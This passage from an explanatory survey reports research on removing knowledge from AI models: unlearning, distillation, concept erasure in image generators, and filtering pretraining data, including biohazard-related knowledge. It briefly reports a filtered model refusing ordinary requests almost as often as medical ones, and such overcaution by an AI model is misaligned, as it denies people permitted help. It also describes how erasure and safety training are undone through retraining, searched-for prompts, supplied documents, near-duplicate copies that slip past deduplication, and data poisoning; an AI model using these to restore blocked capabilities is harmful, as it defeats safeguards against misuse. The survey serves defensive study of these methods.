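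A company that fine-tunes a model on customer records could apply these results by keeping each person's details in separate sentences. But someone removing a fact the model learned in its original training can't control how the internet text was worded. The study also measured how likely the models were to complete sentences correctly, not whether removed facts came back after retraining.

### Editing concepts out of the weights

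*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) presents PISCES, a method that aims to remove a concept from all the MLP vectors that contain it. A vector often contributes to several unrelated concepts, so destroying it can damage other knowledge. PISCES instead uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a vector down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. It finds the features that promote words about the concept, and people check the selection. It then gives those features negative values in the vectors where they are strongest and rebuilds the vectors.

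The table gives the results on Gemma 2 2B as percentages of the original model's accuracy.

| Method | Erased concept | Similar subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 16% | 38% | 57% |
| RMU | 22% | 77% | 92% |
| PISCES | 14% | 84% | 97% |

PISCES removed slightly more information than the other methods and did less harm to the model's knowledge of similar subjects. It needs no further training of the language model, but it requires a suitable autoencoder. Each rebuilt vector contains a small error, and these errors would accumulate if PISCES edited every vector, so it leaves vectors with only a weak trace of the concept unchanged.

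Gur-Arieh and colleagues found PISCES 28–38% more robust than the other methods when they retrained the models on the erased concept. But their main measure of erasure used open questions, which require the model to produce the answer. Suslik and colleagues later found that PISCES performed poorly when they tested erasure with multiple-choice questions. A model can therefore lose the ability to state a fact but still select it from a list.

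### Distilling into a fresh model

Another approach is to start with new weights, as the student did in the logical networks. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models with 100 million parameters in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one model on equal amounts of English and Korean and tried to remove its Korean. For comparison, they trained another on English only.

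The researchers first trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically, so the unlearning looked perfect by any test of outputs. But when they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and learned to imitate the same outputs, was about as slow as the English-only model. The faster learning must therefore have come from what remained in the old weights. Lo and colleagues' work on deleted neurons lacked a control like the third model.

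In practice, a developer has no English-only model for the student to imitate. Lee and colleagues therefore applied an ordinary unlearning method to the bilingual model and trained a new student on its outputs. The student relearned Korean far more slowly than the unlearned model, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never been trained on Korean. The same approach worked for removing multiplication and division from a model that could also add and subtract.

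Training a student from random weights is expensive, so they also tried damaging the old weights only partly:

new starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random noise

When α is 0, the student starts with the unlearned model's weights. When α and β are both 1, it starts from scratch. Values in between keep some of the old model, which saves computing time but may also keep some of the unwanted ability. At its strongest setting, the full procedure, called UNDO, produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the original training data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it.

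For a large model, 60% of the original training compute is still an enormous amount to use for deleting information. It is easier to justify if the developer already planned to distil the model, as companies often do to make a smaller, cheaper version. UNDO also improved resistance to relearning on WMDP, a test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, but the comparison with perfect filtering comes from the small language and arithmetic models.

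Distillation trains a student to imitate the unlearned model, so the student can only be as good as that model. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU reduced accuracy to 6.8% on multiplication and division and to 62% on addition and subtraction. A method that makes the model's answers as uncertain as possible left accuracy at 1.3% on multiplication and division and 80% on addition and subtraction. Distillation after RMU gave weaker protection, probably because RMU produced a worse teacher.

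Distillation also cannot remove a fact that follows from the teacher's other answers. If the teacher still identifies the same man as Camila's husband and Wyatt's father, the student will learn both facts, and anyone who gets them from the student can work out that Wyatt is Camila's child.

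## Erasing a concept from an image generator

Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion generate pictures from written descriptions. A developer may want one to stop producing nudity, a particular artist's style or a copyrighted character. As with language models, most methods alter an existing model instead of training a new one. The concept can survive the change because prompts that the developer didn't think of may still produce it, and because the part of the model that generates the picture may still be able to draw it.

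### From a prompt to a picture

A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors. The model then fills a small grid with random numbers. A neural network, the U-Net, estimates how much of the grid is noise and removes some of it. After perhaps 50 steps, the grid describes a picture, which a decoder converts to full size. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that cross-attention layers inside the U-Net bring in the prompt's vectors, so the words influence every step.

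At each step the U-Net makes one estimate with the prompt and one without it, and the program exaggerates the difference. With a common setting of 7.5, this is

estimate used = estimate without prompt + 7.5 × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

Suppose the estimate for one number in the grid is 0.20 without a prompt and 0.24 with the prompt "church". The program then uses 0.50. If an edit makes the model treat "church" like a blank prompt, both estimates are 0.20 and the prompt no longer steers the picture towards a church. But the U-Net may still be able to complete a picture that already has the outline of a church.

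Erasure methods act in three main places:

| Where the method acts | Examples | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| The link from words to images | UCE, RECE, ESD-x | Changes the cross-attention weights so that the concept's name leads elsewhere |
| The weights that draw | ESD-u, Task Vector, gradient ascent | Changes the U-Net so that it is less likely to draw the concept |
| Sampling only | SLD | Steers each picture away from the concept and leaves the weights alone |

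UCE calculates its edit directly from a formula, without training. RECE repeats a similar calculation, each time looking for inputs that would still produce the concept and removing those too. According to *TEA* (2026), erasure usually lasts longer with methods that retrain the model, but these need more computation and can harm unrelated pictures, while methods that need less computation are easier to get around with reworded prompts.

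### A concept has many names

Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, tested six erasure methods on 79 kinds of object in 11 broad categories. They wrote 64 prompts for each object, optionally specifying one of three sizes, one of three colours and one of three materials, for a total of 5,056 prompts. After erasing a category such as "vehicle", they prompted the model for members of that category, such as "car" or "red car", and used an image classifier to check whether it still produced a vehicle.

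Seven of the 11 categories still appeared more than 80% of the time, whichever method was used to erase them. (This count comes from the paper's results table; its text gives six in one place and eight in another.) Vehicles appeared 96% of the time before erasure and 92–95% afterwards, so erasing the category had almost no effect on its members. The results for vehicles and food are more informative than those for categories such as "outdoor" and "indoor", which hardly name anything that can be drawn.

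All six methods stopped the model from drawing a vehicle when the prompt said "vehicle", but it still drew a bicycle when asked for one. "Bicycle" reaches the U-Net as a different vector, and the model learned to draw bicycles from pictures whose captions probably seldom used the word "vehicle". Deleting the ability to draw bicycles instead could also damage the model's drawings of motorcycles, which have wheels, a frame and handlebars too.

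The methods also erased too much. After Saha and colleagues erased "blue couch", the model could no longer draw a blue chair, whichever method they had used. When they erased "bench" and asked for a wooden bench and a bird, the model drew a wooden bird. On average across their tests of individual concepts, 23–34% of the prompts that should have failed still worked, while accuracy on everything else fell from 92% to 53–67%.

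Erasing an object's variants one after another worked better than erasing them all at once. But with two of the methods, the generator still drew things that looked like couches after all 63 variants of "couch" had been erased this way.

### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways an erasure method might work. Guidance-based avoidance steers the model away from a concept when someone asks for it but leaves it able to draw the concept. Destruction-based removal makes the model unlikely to draw the concept under any circumstances.

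An ordinary prompt can't distinguish a model that has lost the concept of a dog from one that only avoids drawing dogs, because both will draw something else when asked for a dog. Lu and colleagues therefore tested seven erasure methods on ten objects and three art styles with several kinds of probe. Some probes search for an unusual input that brings the concept back. Others supply visual context, such as an image with a part missing or one partly generated by the original model. Another adds randomness during generation, in case the concept lies close to the model's usual path.

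The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept. The last column shows accuracy on unrelated concepts, where higher is better. The classifier recognised the target concepts in about 78% of the original model's pictures of them.

| Method | Ordinary prompt | Searched-for input | Picture begun by the original model | Added randomness | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
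| UCE | 4% | 71% | 62% | 22% | 75% |
| ESD-x | 4% | 66% | 55% | 31% | 71% |
| RECE | 4% | 58% | 45% | 13% | 72% |
| ESD-u | 1% | 32% | 37% | 28% | 70% |
| STEREO | 0% | 6% | 21% | 1% | 53% |
| Task Vector | 2% | 6% | 6% | 11% | 60% |
| Gradient ascent | 1% | 1% | 3% | 3% | 52% |

All seven methods look successful in the first column. But UCE and ESD-x, which edit the link from words to images, fail badly when the concept is introduced in another way. Gradient ascent comes closest to destroying the concept. STEREO, which trains the model against inputs found to revive the concept, resists new searches for such inputs well, but it often finishes a picture of the concept that the original model started.

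Some of these probes give the model part of the answer. After the original model has run 10 of its 50 steps, the picture may already contain the rough shape of a church. The low scores for gradient ascent suggest that the probe alone isn't enough to produce the concept, but the model it produces also draws unrelated things poorly, so its scores may be low for that reason instead. A better control would be an undamaged model that had never seen the concept.

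The missing-part test is even harder to interpret. All seven methods had recognition rates of 62–69%, but the classifier was given the whole picture, including the part the researchers had left visible. Their examples are more persuasive. After Task Vector erased Van Gogh's style, the model could still fill in a recognisable *Starry Night*.

Lu and colleagues tracked what replaced each concept as they increased the strength of the erasure. Gradient ascent and Task Vector tended to produce one substitute, as if generation were still directed toward the concept but could reach only its nearest neighbour. ESD produced more varied images, similar to those the model generates without a prompt. This supports the distinction, although the researchers say that avoidance can sometimes produce consistent substitutes too. In the conference version of the paper, a new probe that uses a classifier to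 steer generation revealed traces of the concepts in models that had resisted the other tests. The researchers concluded that most existing methods rely on avoidance.

Later changes to the weights can also undo an erasure. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, found that brief further training often restored concepts erased with UCE or ESD. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) notes that developers of erasure methods still pay little attention to whether the erasure lasts when someone adapts the model.

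### Measuring how hard the concept is to reach

Tests that search for a prompt to recover the erased concept depend on how good the search is. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *No Concept Escapes the Audit* that checking a model's outputs can't show what the network still encodes, and they propose building an internal audit into the erasure. Two audits from November 2026 also look inside the model, using different methods.

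Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Attacks*, measures the smallest total push that makes the model draw the concept. The weights and the prompt stay the same, and the push acts on the drawing process. Two image-recognition systems have to agree that the concept has appeared. In theory, the size of the smallest push, called the barrier, is

barrier = −ln(probability that the model draws the concept unaided)

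so a model that draws a church once in 1,000 pictures has a barrier of 6.9. To check the measure, Zhu also generated 1,500 pictures from each model with prompts that named the concept, and counted how often it appeared using separate detectors. These are the results for nudity:

| Method | Barrier | Pictures with nudity |
|---|---|---|
| RECE | 224.5 | 1.4% |
| ESD | 75.5 | 9.8% |
| UCE | 3.9 | 16.4% |
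| SLD | near 0 | 85.5% |
| No erasure | near 0 | 88.2% |

The order is the same in both columns, but the barriers can't be literal probabilities. A barrier of 75.5 would mean that fewer than one picture in 10³² showed nudity, whereas about one in ten of the ESD model's pictures did. Zhu therefore relies only on the rankings. Across objects and styles, the average barrier was 258 for ESD, 146 for UCE and 4 for SLD. In a direct comparison on three objects, RECE averaged 277 and UCE 107.

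In all 18 comparisons between two methods that had erased the same concept, the one with the higher barrier leaked less. Eleven of these involved SLD, which is easy to beat, so the other seven are the stronger test. A much simpler measure, how far the weights had moved from the original, ranked the methods almost as well. But it requires the original weights and can't assess SLD, which doesn't change them.

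The choice of prompts also matters. On a standard set of less explicit prompts, SLD's rate of nudity was 14%, much lower than 85.5%, but the unaltered model's rate on the same prompts was only 20%.

### Restoring a few internal features

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, trained sparse autoencoders, which PISCES uses for language models, on the original model. They looked for features that responded to a concept before erasure but much less afterwards, then gave the erased model a signal based on the original values of about 30 such features. They counted the concept as recovered if it returned much more often than it did with randomly chosen features.

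They planned to test six methods on 13 concepts, but dropped 11 of the 78 combinations, mostly because the concept still appeared too often with ordinary prompts. Of the remaining 67, they recovered 40. They don't rank the methods, but their results give these totals, from the lowest share recovered to the highest:

| Method | Objects and nudity | Styles, characters and logos | All |
|---|---|---|---|
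| ESD-u | 3 of 5 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 13 |
| MACE | 5 of 5 | 2 of 7 | 7 of 12 |
| ESD-x | 5 of 5 | 3 of 8 | 8 of 13 |
| SPEED | 4 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 4 of 6 |
| UCE | 5 of 5 | 4 of 8 | 9 of 13 |
| SDErasure | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 7 of 10 |

Of the six methods, only ESD-u didn't edit the cross-attention weights. The other five edited only those weights, and the audit recovered every object and every case of nudity they had erased. The order among these five means little because the audit didn't cover the same concepts for each method.

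The totals are probably too high, because they use the better of two versions of the audit for each combination and because the researchers had already seen some test results when they made design choices. When they tried new scenes with cats erased by UCE, they recovered the cat in 7 of 48 pictures (15%), compared with 76% in the main test and none with random features. This rate would not have met their standard for recovery.

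The detectors could also mistake a texture for the concept. Some "recovered" cats were patches of fur. In the main test, 94% of the pictures from one model counted as recovering the style of Georges Seurat, who painted in small dots. When Shi and colleagues let the detector answer "a pointillist painting" instead, the share fell to 19%.

The experiment shows that the erased network can still turn a signal from the original model into a picture. But even a convincing picture of a cat doesn't prove that the erased model had kept the concept, because the signal could produce a cat when the prompt didn't mention one.

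### Where the audits agree

ESD and UCE are the only methods that both audits tested, and both place ESD ahead. This agreement is weaker than it looks because Zhu used ESD-x, which beat UCE by only one concept in Shi and colleagues' audit. Lu and colleagues found the reverse when they added randomness. Their other probes fit better with the large gap between ESD-u and the methods that edit only cross-attention, but Zhu didn't test ESD-u.

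RECE is the clearest case of a method that passes one test and fails another. It had the highest barriers and the lowest leakage in Zhu's direct comparisons, but Lu and colleagues recovered 58% of its erased concepts by searching for an input. Both results can be true because Zhu keeps the prompt fixed and changes the path the model takes to generate the image, while an input search looks for a prompt that the edit didn't cover. Zhu reports other models that are hard to push towards a concept but easy to lead there with text, and recommends using both tests.

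Results for the same method can also differ between studies that use ordinary prompts. In Lu and colleagues' test, UCE let through 4% of concepts on average, but in Zhu's it let through 86% of churches and 77% of garbage trucks. This may be partly because Zhu counted an object as present if it was among the classifier's top five guesses.

### What deeper erasure costs

The three methods that best resisted Lu and colleagues' input search scored 52–60% on unrelated concepts, while the other four scored 70–75%. Weakening the model's ability to draw one thing seems to damage its ability to draw others, especially similar ones. It isn't always clear which losses count as damage. For example, Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh's style should also erase that of Edvard Munch, whose paintings look similar.

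The trade-off isn't fixed, though. RECE leaked far less than UCE in Zhu's tests, and it scored only about three points lower on unrelated concepts in tests by Lu and colleagues. Zhu also found that pictures from ESD and UCE models matched unrelated prompts about as well as the original model's did, though ESD changed those pictures slightly more than UCE did.

Zhu then used the audit to repair erased models by finding the internal directions behind the remaining leaks and removing them from the cross-attention weights. For UCE, this reduced nudity from 16.2% of pictures to none of 1,500, and changed unrelated pictures no more than a normal UCE edit does. Removing random directions instead left nudity in 1.4% of pictures.

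Repairing RECE's erasure of churches was harder. The patch reduced leakage from 7.1% to 2.1%, whereas simply erasing the word "church" again raised it to 28.5%. Zhu measured the side effects with FID, a standard score for how much a collection of pictures has changed:

| Patch for churches | Pictures with a church | Change in unrelated pictures (FID) |
|---|---|---|
| Gentler version | 2.3% | 61 |
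| Main version | 2.1% | 89 |
| Strongest version | 0.07% | 288 |

The strongest patch let through one church in 1,500 pictures, but it damaged unrelated pictures beyond the limit Zhu had set in advance.

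## Filtering dangerous topics out of pretraining data

Deleting knowledge from a trained model is difficult, so a developer may try to stop the model from learning it by filtering the data, which means removing documents or passages from the training set before training starts. Filtering matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because their developers can't monitor how people use them, withdraw copies or stop users from retraining them.

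By 2025 several AI companies had said they filtered harmful material from their training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) noted in *Deep Ignorance* that none had explained exactly what they removed or how well it worked. The team, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford University, trained several models from scratch to test how well such filtering works.

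### A filter in two stages

The training set contained about 410 million web documents. The researchers wanted to remove biology that could be misused, and as a stand-in for it they used 24,453 scientific papers that experts had linked to such topics but that are fairly harmless in themselves.

The first stage takes little compute because it only searches each document for listed terms. To make the list, the researchers used a language model to extract technical terms from 15,231 of the papers, then kept 6,178 terms that were rare in other biology papers. A document passes if it contains fewer than two of these terms, and about 92% of the web documents passed.

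In the second stage, a classifier gave each document that the word list flagged a score from 0 to 1. The researchers removed a document if any part of it scored above 0.0105, so a document stayed in only if the classifier rated every part as almost certainly harmless. Building and running both stages took less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model.

They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of selected material that included many scientific papers. The "strong filter" used only the word list, which removed 8.42% of the web documents and 9.36% of the selected ones. The "weak filter" treated the web documents the same way but used the classifier to keep some of the selected documents that the word list had caught, so it removed 4.96% of the selected documents.

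Most of the web documents that the word list deleted were probably irrelevant. In tests, the list flagged 98% of the target documents, but only 44–58% of the documents it flagged were targets, and target documents are much rarer on the web than they were in the test sets. Adding the classifier, with a threshold of 0.5, reduced the share of web documents removed to 0.94%, about a ninth of what the word list removed alone.

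### What the filtered models still knew

The researchers tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions about the same area of biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so they made two stricter versions. For the first, they removed 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the answer options alone. For the second, they never showed the model the four options together, and instead compared the probability it assigned to each one.

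| Training data | Stricter multiple choice | Options scored separately | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |

Guessing scores 25% in the first two columns. The filtered models scored close to that when the tester scored the options separately, but on multiple choice they kept about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. The last column averages four tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, and shows no clear harm from filtering. EleutherAI's own article on *Deep Ignorance* calls this surprising, given how much text the word list removed, and concludes that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much.

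The filtered models might have scored lower only because they had seen fewer exam questions. To check, the researchers gave the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one extra training on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both scores rose by about two points, so the gap remained.

### Training the knowledge back in

Next the researchers attacked the models by training them on the collection of target papers that the exam questions drew on. Over 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, the filtered models' scores rose but stayed below those of the unfiltered model. The researchers also attacked models protected by circuit breaking, which retrains a finished model to scramble its internal vectors when the unwanted topic comes up. These models soon scored about as well as the unfiltered model.

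A second attack used Wikipedia articles unrelated to the target. The circuit-broken models recovered again, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. Since the articles didn't supply the answers, the circuit-broken models must still have contained them, as in Deeb and Roger's relearning test.

Teaching the filtered models false information gave no extra protection. The researchers had a language model rewrite the target papers with errors and added these versions to the training data, but this often raised the models' exam scores. They suspect that text resembling biology helped the models exploit clues in the exam.

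The first attack ran for more steps than any in the ten earlier studies the researchers compared it with, but it was still small. It took about 17 hours on two graphics processors and used 300 million tokens, around 0.05% of the models' original training data. In the conference version of *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They argue that good data would be harder to get, since the WMDP papers and exams cost more than $200,000 to produce. EleutherAI describes the models as tamper-resistant rather than tamper-proof, and hopes this is enough against attackers with little data.

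### Answers supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use the missing information if someone provides it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts from the target papers. Without the abstract, the filtered models did little better than guessing. With the abstract in the prompt, they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model, because the filter had removed facts without affecting the models' ability to read.

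Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who first retrained the model and then supplied the abstracts.

*Deep Ignorance* played down this problem in a footnote, arguing that a person with a search tool could look up the information without the model. O'Brien no longer finds that convincing. In late 2026 he wrote that the work may have made filtering look better than it is, and that it should have stressed that filtering is not enough for open-weight models. He pointed out that he can program but still benefits greatly from AI agents that program for him. By the same reasoning, a model that can work with hazardous documents may help someone who already has them. He expects even aggressive filtering to stop working as models improve.

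The same weakness could be useful for models that stay on a company's servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could give a filtered model access to a specialist library only when serving trusted users.

### Near-duplicates

Filters can also miss copies of the information in the training set itself. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, looked for 50-token passages that a model could complete exactly when given the first half. A model with 1.6 billion parameters could do this for 151,598 passages. The researchers deleted every exact copy of these passages and trained a new model from scratch, which could still complete about 40% of them.

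The researchers searched the training data for a random sample of the surviving passages and found near-copies of every one. A stricter filter, which deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, reduced the share to about 1%. Many of the remaining passages were predictable sequences, such as counting in Roman numerals, which a model can continue without having seen them. But five tokens can be an ordinary phrase, so a filter this strict also deletes unrelated text.

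Someone can also hide copies deliberately. Liu and colleagues took a text that was too recent for the models to have seen and made up to 2,000 damaged versions of it, replacing about half of the tokens with random ones in different places each time. After training on these versions, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could complete the original exactly. Each version had different errors, so the model could combine them to recover the text, as with noisy copies in an error-correcting code.

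Near-copies of a text contribute to what a model remembers, even when the model can't recite the text. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) invented 100 passages of 100 tokens and inserted ten copies of each into books. They trained a model on the books, then measured how well its predictions distinguished these passages from similar ones it had never seen.

| What the books contained | AUROC |
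|---|---|
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| Ten copies, with 4 tokens replaced in nine of them | 0.87 |
| Ten copies, with 32 tokens replaced in nine of them | 0.68 |
| One copy | 0.59 |

Replacing four tokens made almost no difference. But the usual tools for removing repeated text look for identical stretches of at least 50 tokens, so four well-placed changes are enough for them to miss a repeated passage. In The Pile, a widely used training set, almost 30% of the repeated passages the researchers examined also had a near-copy that differed by four tokens or fewer.

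### Facts scattered across documents

A model may also be able to recover a fact from documents that never state it. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi et al., 2024) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between well-known cities and a place named only "City 50337". When asked which city this was, the model could identify it as Paris. It could also name the country and a common local food, although the new training data contained neither.

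One distance, such as 16,900 km from Sydney, only places the city somewhere on a circle. A second distance narrows this to at most two points, and a third usually determines which is correct. The researchers left out cities within 2,000 km of the answer so that the model couldn't pick a close neighbour, and added errors to the distances so that it couldn't match them to figures it had memorised.

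A filter that judges documents one at a time would find nothing to remove here, just as an audit of single fields misses an xor pair. The model combined information across documents during training. It essentially failed when it was instead given up to 200 of the examples in the prompt and not allowed to reason in writing.

The experiment made the inference easier than it would usually be for a hazardous topic. The training data included about 5,000 examples for each hidden city, all with the same label, and the model had already learned where Paris was and what people eat there. Treutlein and colleagues also tested other kinds of hidden information, such as a coin's bias, which the model had to infer from individual flips. They found the ability unreliable, particularly for smaller models and complicated patterns. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave to both.

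### Documents that the classifier misses

Suppose a training set contains 100,000 relevant documents and a filter with 95% recall misses 5,000 of them. If the developer then collects ten times as much text of the same kind, the filter misses 50,000 at the same recall, and the model has ten times as many relevant documents to learn from.

The number of facts that survive filtering depends on how often each one appears. Suppose the 100,000 documents cover 5,000 facts, with each fact in 20 documents, and the filter's mistakes are independent. At 95% recall, a given fact has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of surviving in at least one document.

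| Recall | Documents left | Facts left in at least one document | Facts left in at least five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5,000 | 3,208 | 13 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 910 | 0 |
| 99.9% | 100 | 99 | 0 |

After the 95% filter, a model that needs five examples to learn a fact could learn only 13 facts, while a model that needs one example could learn more than 3,000. Larger models generally learn from fewer examples, so a filter that works for one model may fail for a larger one.

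*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) raises this concern, citing research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in a training set to change a model's behaviour. The number of documents needed stayed roughly constant as models grew, even though they made up a shrinking share of the data. The planted documents were designed to have an effect, so this is only indirect evidence about ordinary facts.

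A real filter's mistakes are also correlated. A word list taken from scientific papers could miss most discussions in everyday language, leaving some facts in many documents. O'Brien and colleagues tried to reduce this problem for their classifier by having a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles. But they measured the word list's 98% recall mostly on papers and these rewrites, so recall may be lower on other kinds of text.

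### Filtering single tokens

A filter that works on whole documents can remove a short passage on an unwanted topic only by discarding the rest of the document too. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed only the tokens related to the topic. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and tried to stop models from learning it while preserving their knowledge of biology. In one of their examples, a token filter can remove a brief mention of food poisoning from an article about growing vegetables in water and keep the rest.

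They labelled a sample of text using features from a sparse autoencoder. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker signs of medical content, to cover whole phrases. Finally, they used the sample to train a classifier small enough to run on the full training set.

Training could use the labels to either mask or remove the medical tokens. Masking keeps the tokens as context but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal also replaces them with a blank marker, so the model doesn't receive them even as context.

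Token filtering had a much larger effect than document filtering. With token filtering, the largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. Both methods worked better on larger models. On two medical exams, both left the models close to guessing, so the exams hardly separated the methods. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no visible effect on more distant subjects.

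The researchers achieved this with imperfect labels. Their classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens, and those labels also contained errors. When they flipped more labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective.

Developers with a poor classifier can partly compensate by removing anything that looks even slightly related to the topic they want to filter out. Rathi and Radford found that this improves the trade-off between removing medical knowledge and keeping other knowledge, if the model is large enough to learn the other subjects from the remaining data. But this filtering also makes the model somewhat worse at everything.

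Token classifiers learned better from poor labels than document classifiers did. When a small classifier labelled the training examples for a larger one, the larger token classifier became more accurate than the small one, while the larger document classifier became less accurate.

Filtering could make a model harder to control, because the model might not recognise the subject it should refuse to discuss. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions and answer others. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The token-filtered model declined medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable increase in other refusals. They think this is because a token-filtered model only has to distinguish familiar text from unfamiliar text. Consistent with this, filtered models had trouble telling neurology from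 infectious disease, so a developer couldn't easily give them different rules for two filtered subjects.

### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Another approach keeps the unwanted documents but controls which weights learn from them. For each training example, a network calculates a gradient, which determines how much to change each weight. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) block parts of the gradient so that chosen examples change only chosen parts of the network. After training, the developer deletes the part that learned the unwanted content. If the method works, no other copy of that content remains in the weights.

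Shilov and colleagues developed a version named selective gradient masking (SGTM). It reserves a few attention heads and neurons in each layer for the target and treats three kinds of text differently:

| Text | What happens during training |
|---|---|
| Labelled as target | Only the reserved weights change |
| Confidently labelled as other text | The reserved weights are off, so the rest learn to work without them |
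| Unlabelled | Any weight can change |

Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise, they respond to target text even when it is unlabelled, and most of the learning happens there, though the other weights may still learn some of it. The researchers confirmed this by measuring the gradients. Cloud and colleagues had predicted the effect and named it absorption, and their own version still worked when only half of the target examples were labelled.

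To measure how much escapes, Shilov and colleagues trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, then deleted the weights reserved for Spanish. In one test, they left 20% of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. A filter using the same labels would have left all 144 million tokens in the training data.

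For the largest model, with 64 million parameters, this leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. Smaller models leaked more. Since the researchers chose the unlabelled stories at random, these results may be better than a developer would get from a classifier that consistently misses one kind of text.

In a test on Wikipedia, the researchers used labels from a real classifier to try to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters. They compared SGTM with two filters. One deleted only articles labelled as biology, and the stricter one also deleted medicine, chemistry and environmental science. SGTM removed more biology than either filter and preserved more of the related subjects than the strict one. It also slowed the learning of general knowledge, which the researchers put at 5% of the computation in one part of the paper and 6% in another.

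Both teams then retrained their models on the removed subject until the models predicted it as well as the unfiltered model did. They compared the results with those for RMU, which unlearns a topic after training. The table shows how many tokens of retraining it took to undo each method, relative to RMU.

| Method | Medicine, 1.8 billion parameters | Biology, 254 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
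| RMU | 1 | 1 |
| Document filter | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| Strict document filter | – | 7 |
| Token masking | 3 | – |
| Token removal | 13 | – |
| SGTM | – | 7 |

All the methods used during training beat RMU, but the advantage of document filtering ranged from 1.5 to 7 times. Rathi and Radford's figure may be lower partly because they searched for the learning rate that let each of their models catch up fastest. Differences in subject and model size may also matter. SGTM matched the strict filter, but it is hard to compare with token removal because nobody tested the two in the same experiment.

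One practical advantage of SGTM over filtering is that a single training run produces both a model with knowledge of the subject and, after the deletion, one without it. A developer could give the first to trusted researchers and the second to everyone else. But Shilov and colleagues tested only tiny models and measured only how well those models predicted text. They also expect SGTM, like filtering, to be vulnerable when someone supplies the missing information in the prompt.

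### Which content filtering suits

Filtering did better than deleting knowledge after training because it leaves less in the model for an attacker to reactivate. An attacker who retrains an unlearned model may only have to undo the suppression of what it already learned, but a filtered model has to learn the subject from whatever data the attacker provides.

This advantage should be largest for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents and can't easily be worked out from the rest. Specialised laboratory knowledge may be an example. Reliably removing a fact that follows from ordinary textbooks would mean removing the textbooks too.

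Filtering also seems poorly suited to preventing general tendencies, such as producing insults or agreeing to harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which models trained with less toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour. They retested models from one of these studies and found that filtering didn't consistently make them more resistant to retraining. They speculate that this is because being abusive requires no precise knowledge. Rathi and Radford add that, after filtering, the words used in toxic text still appear in other contexts, whereas specialist terms may disappear almost completely.

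It isn't clear how long the advantage will last for scientific knowledge. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, up to 1.8 billion parameters, but they warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples that a filter misses, or from a handful found with a search tool. They expect filtering to remain useful even then, because the model would have to reason at length about the unfamiliar subject, and a monitoring system could spot this. That would help a company that runs the model on its own servers, but someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without the monitor.

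## Traits that pass through filtered model-generated data

The filters in the previous section look for text about an unwanted subject. Developers also train models on text written by other models. A filter can remove every mention of a trait from that text, and the new model can still acquire the trait. Researchers call this subliminal learning.

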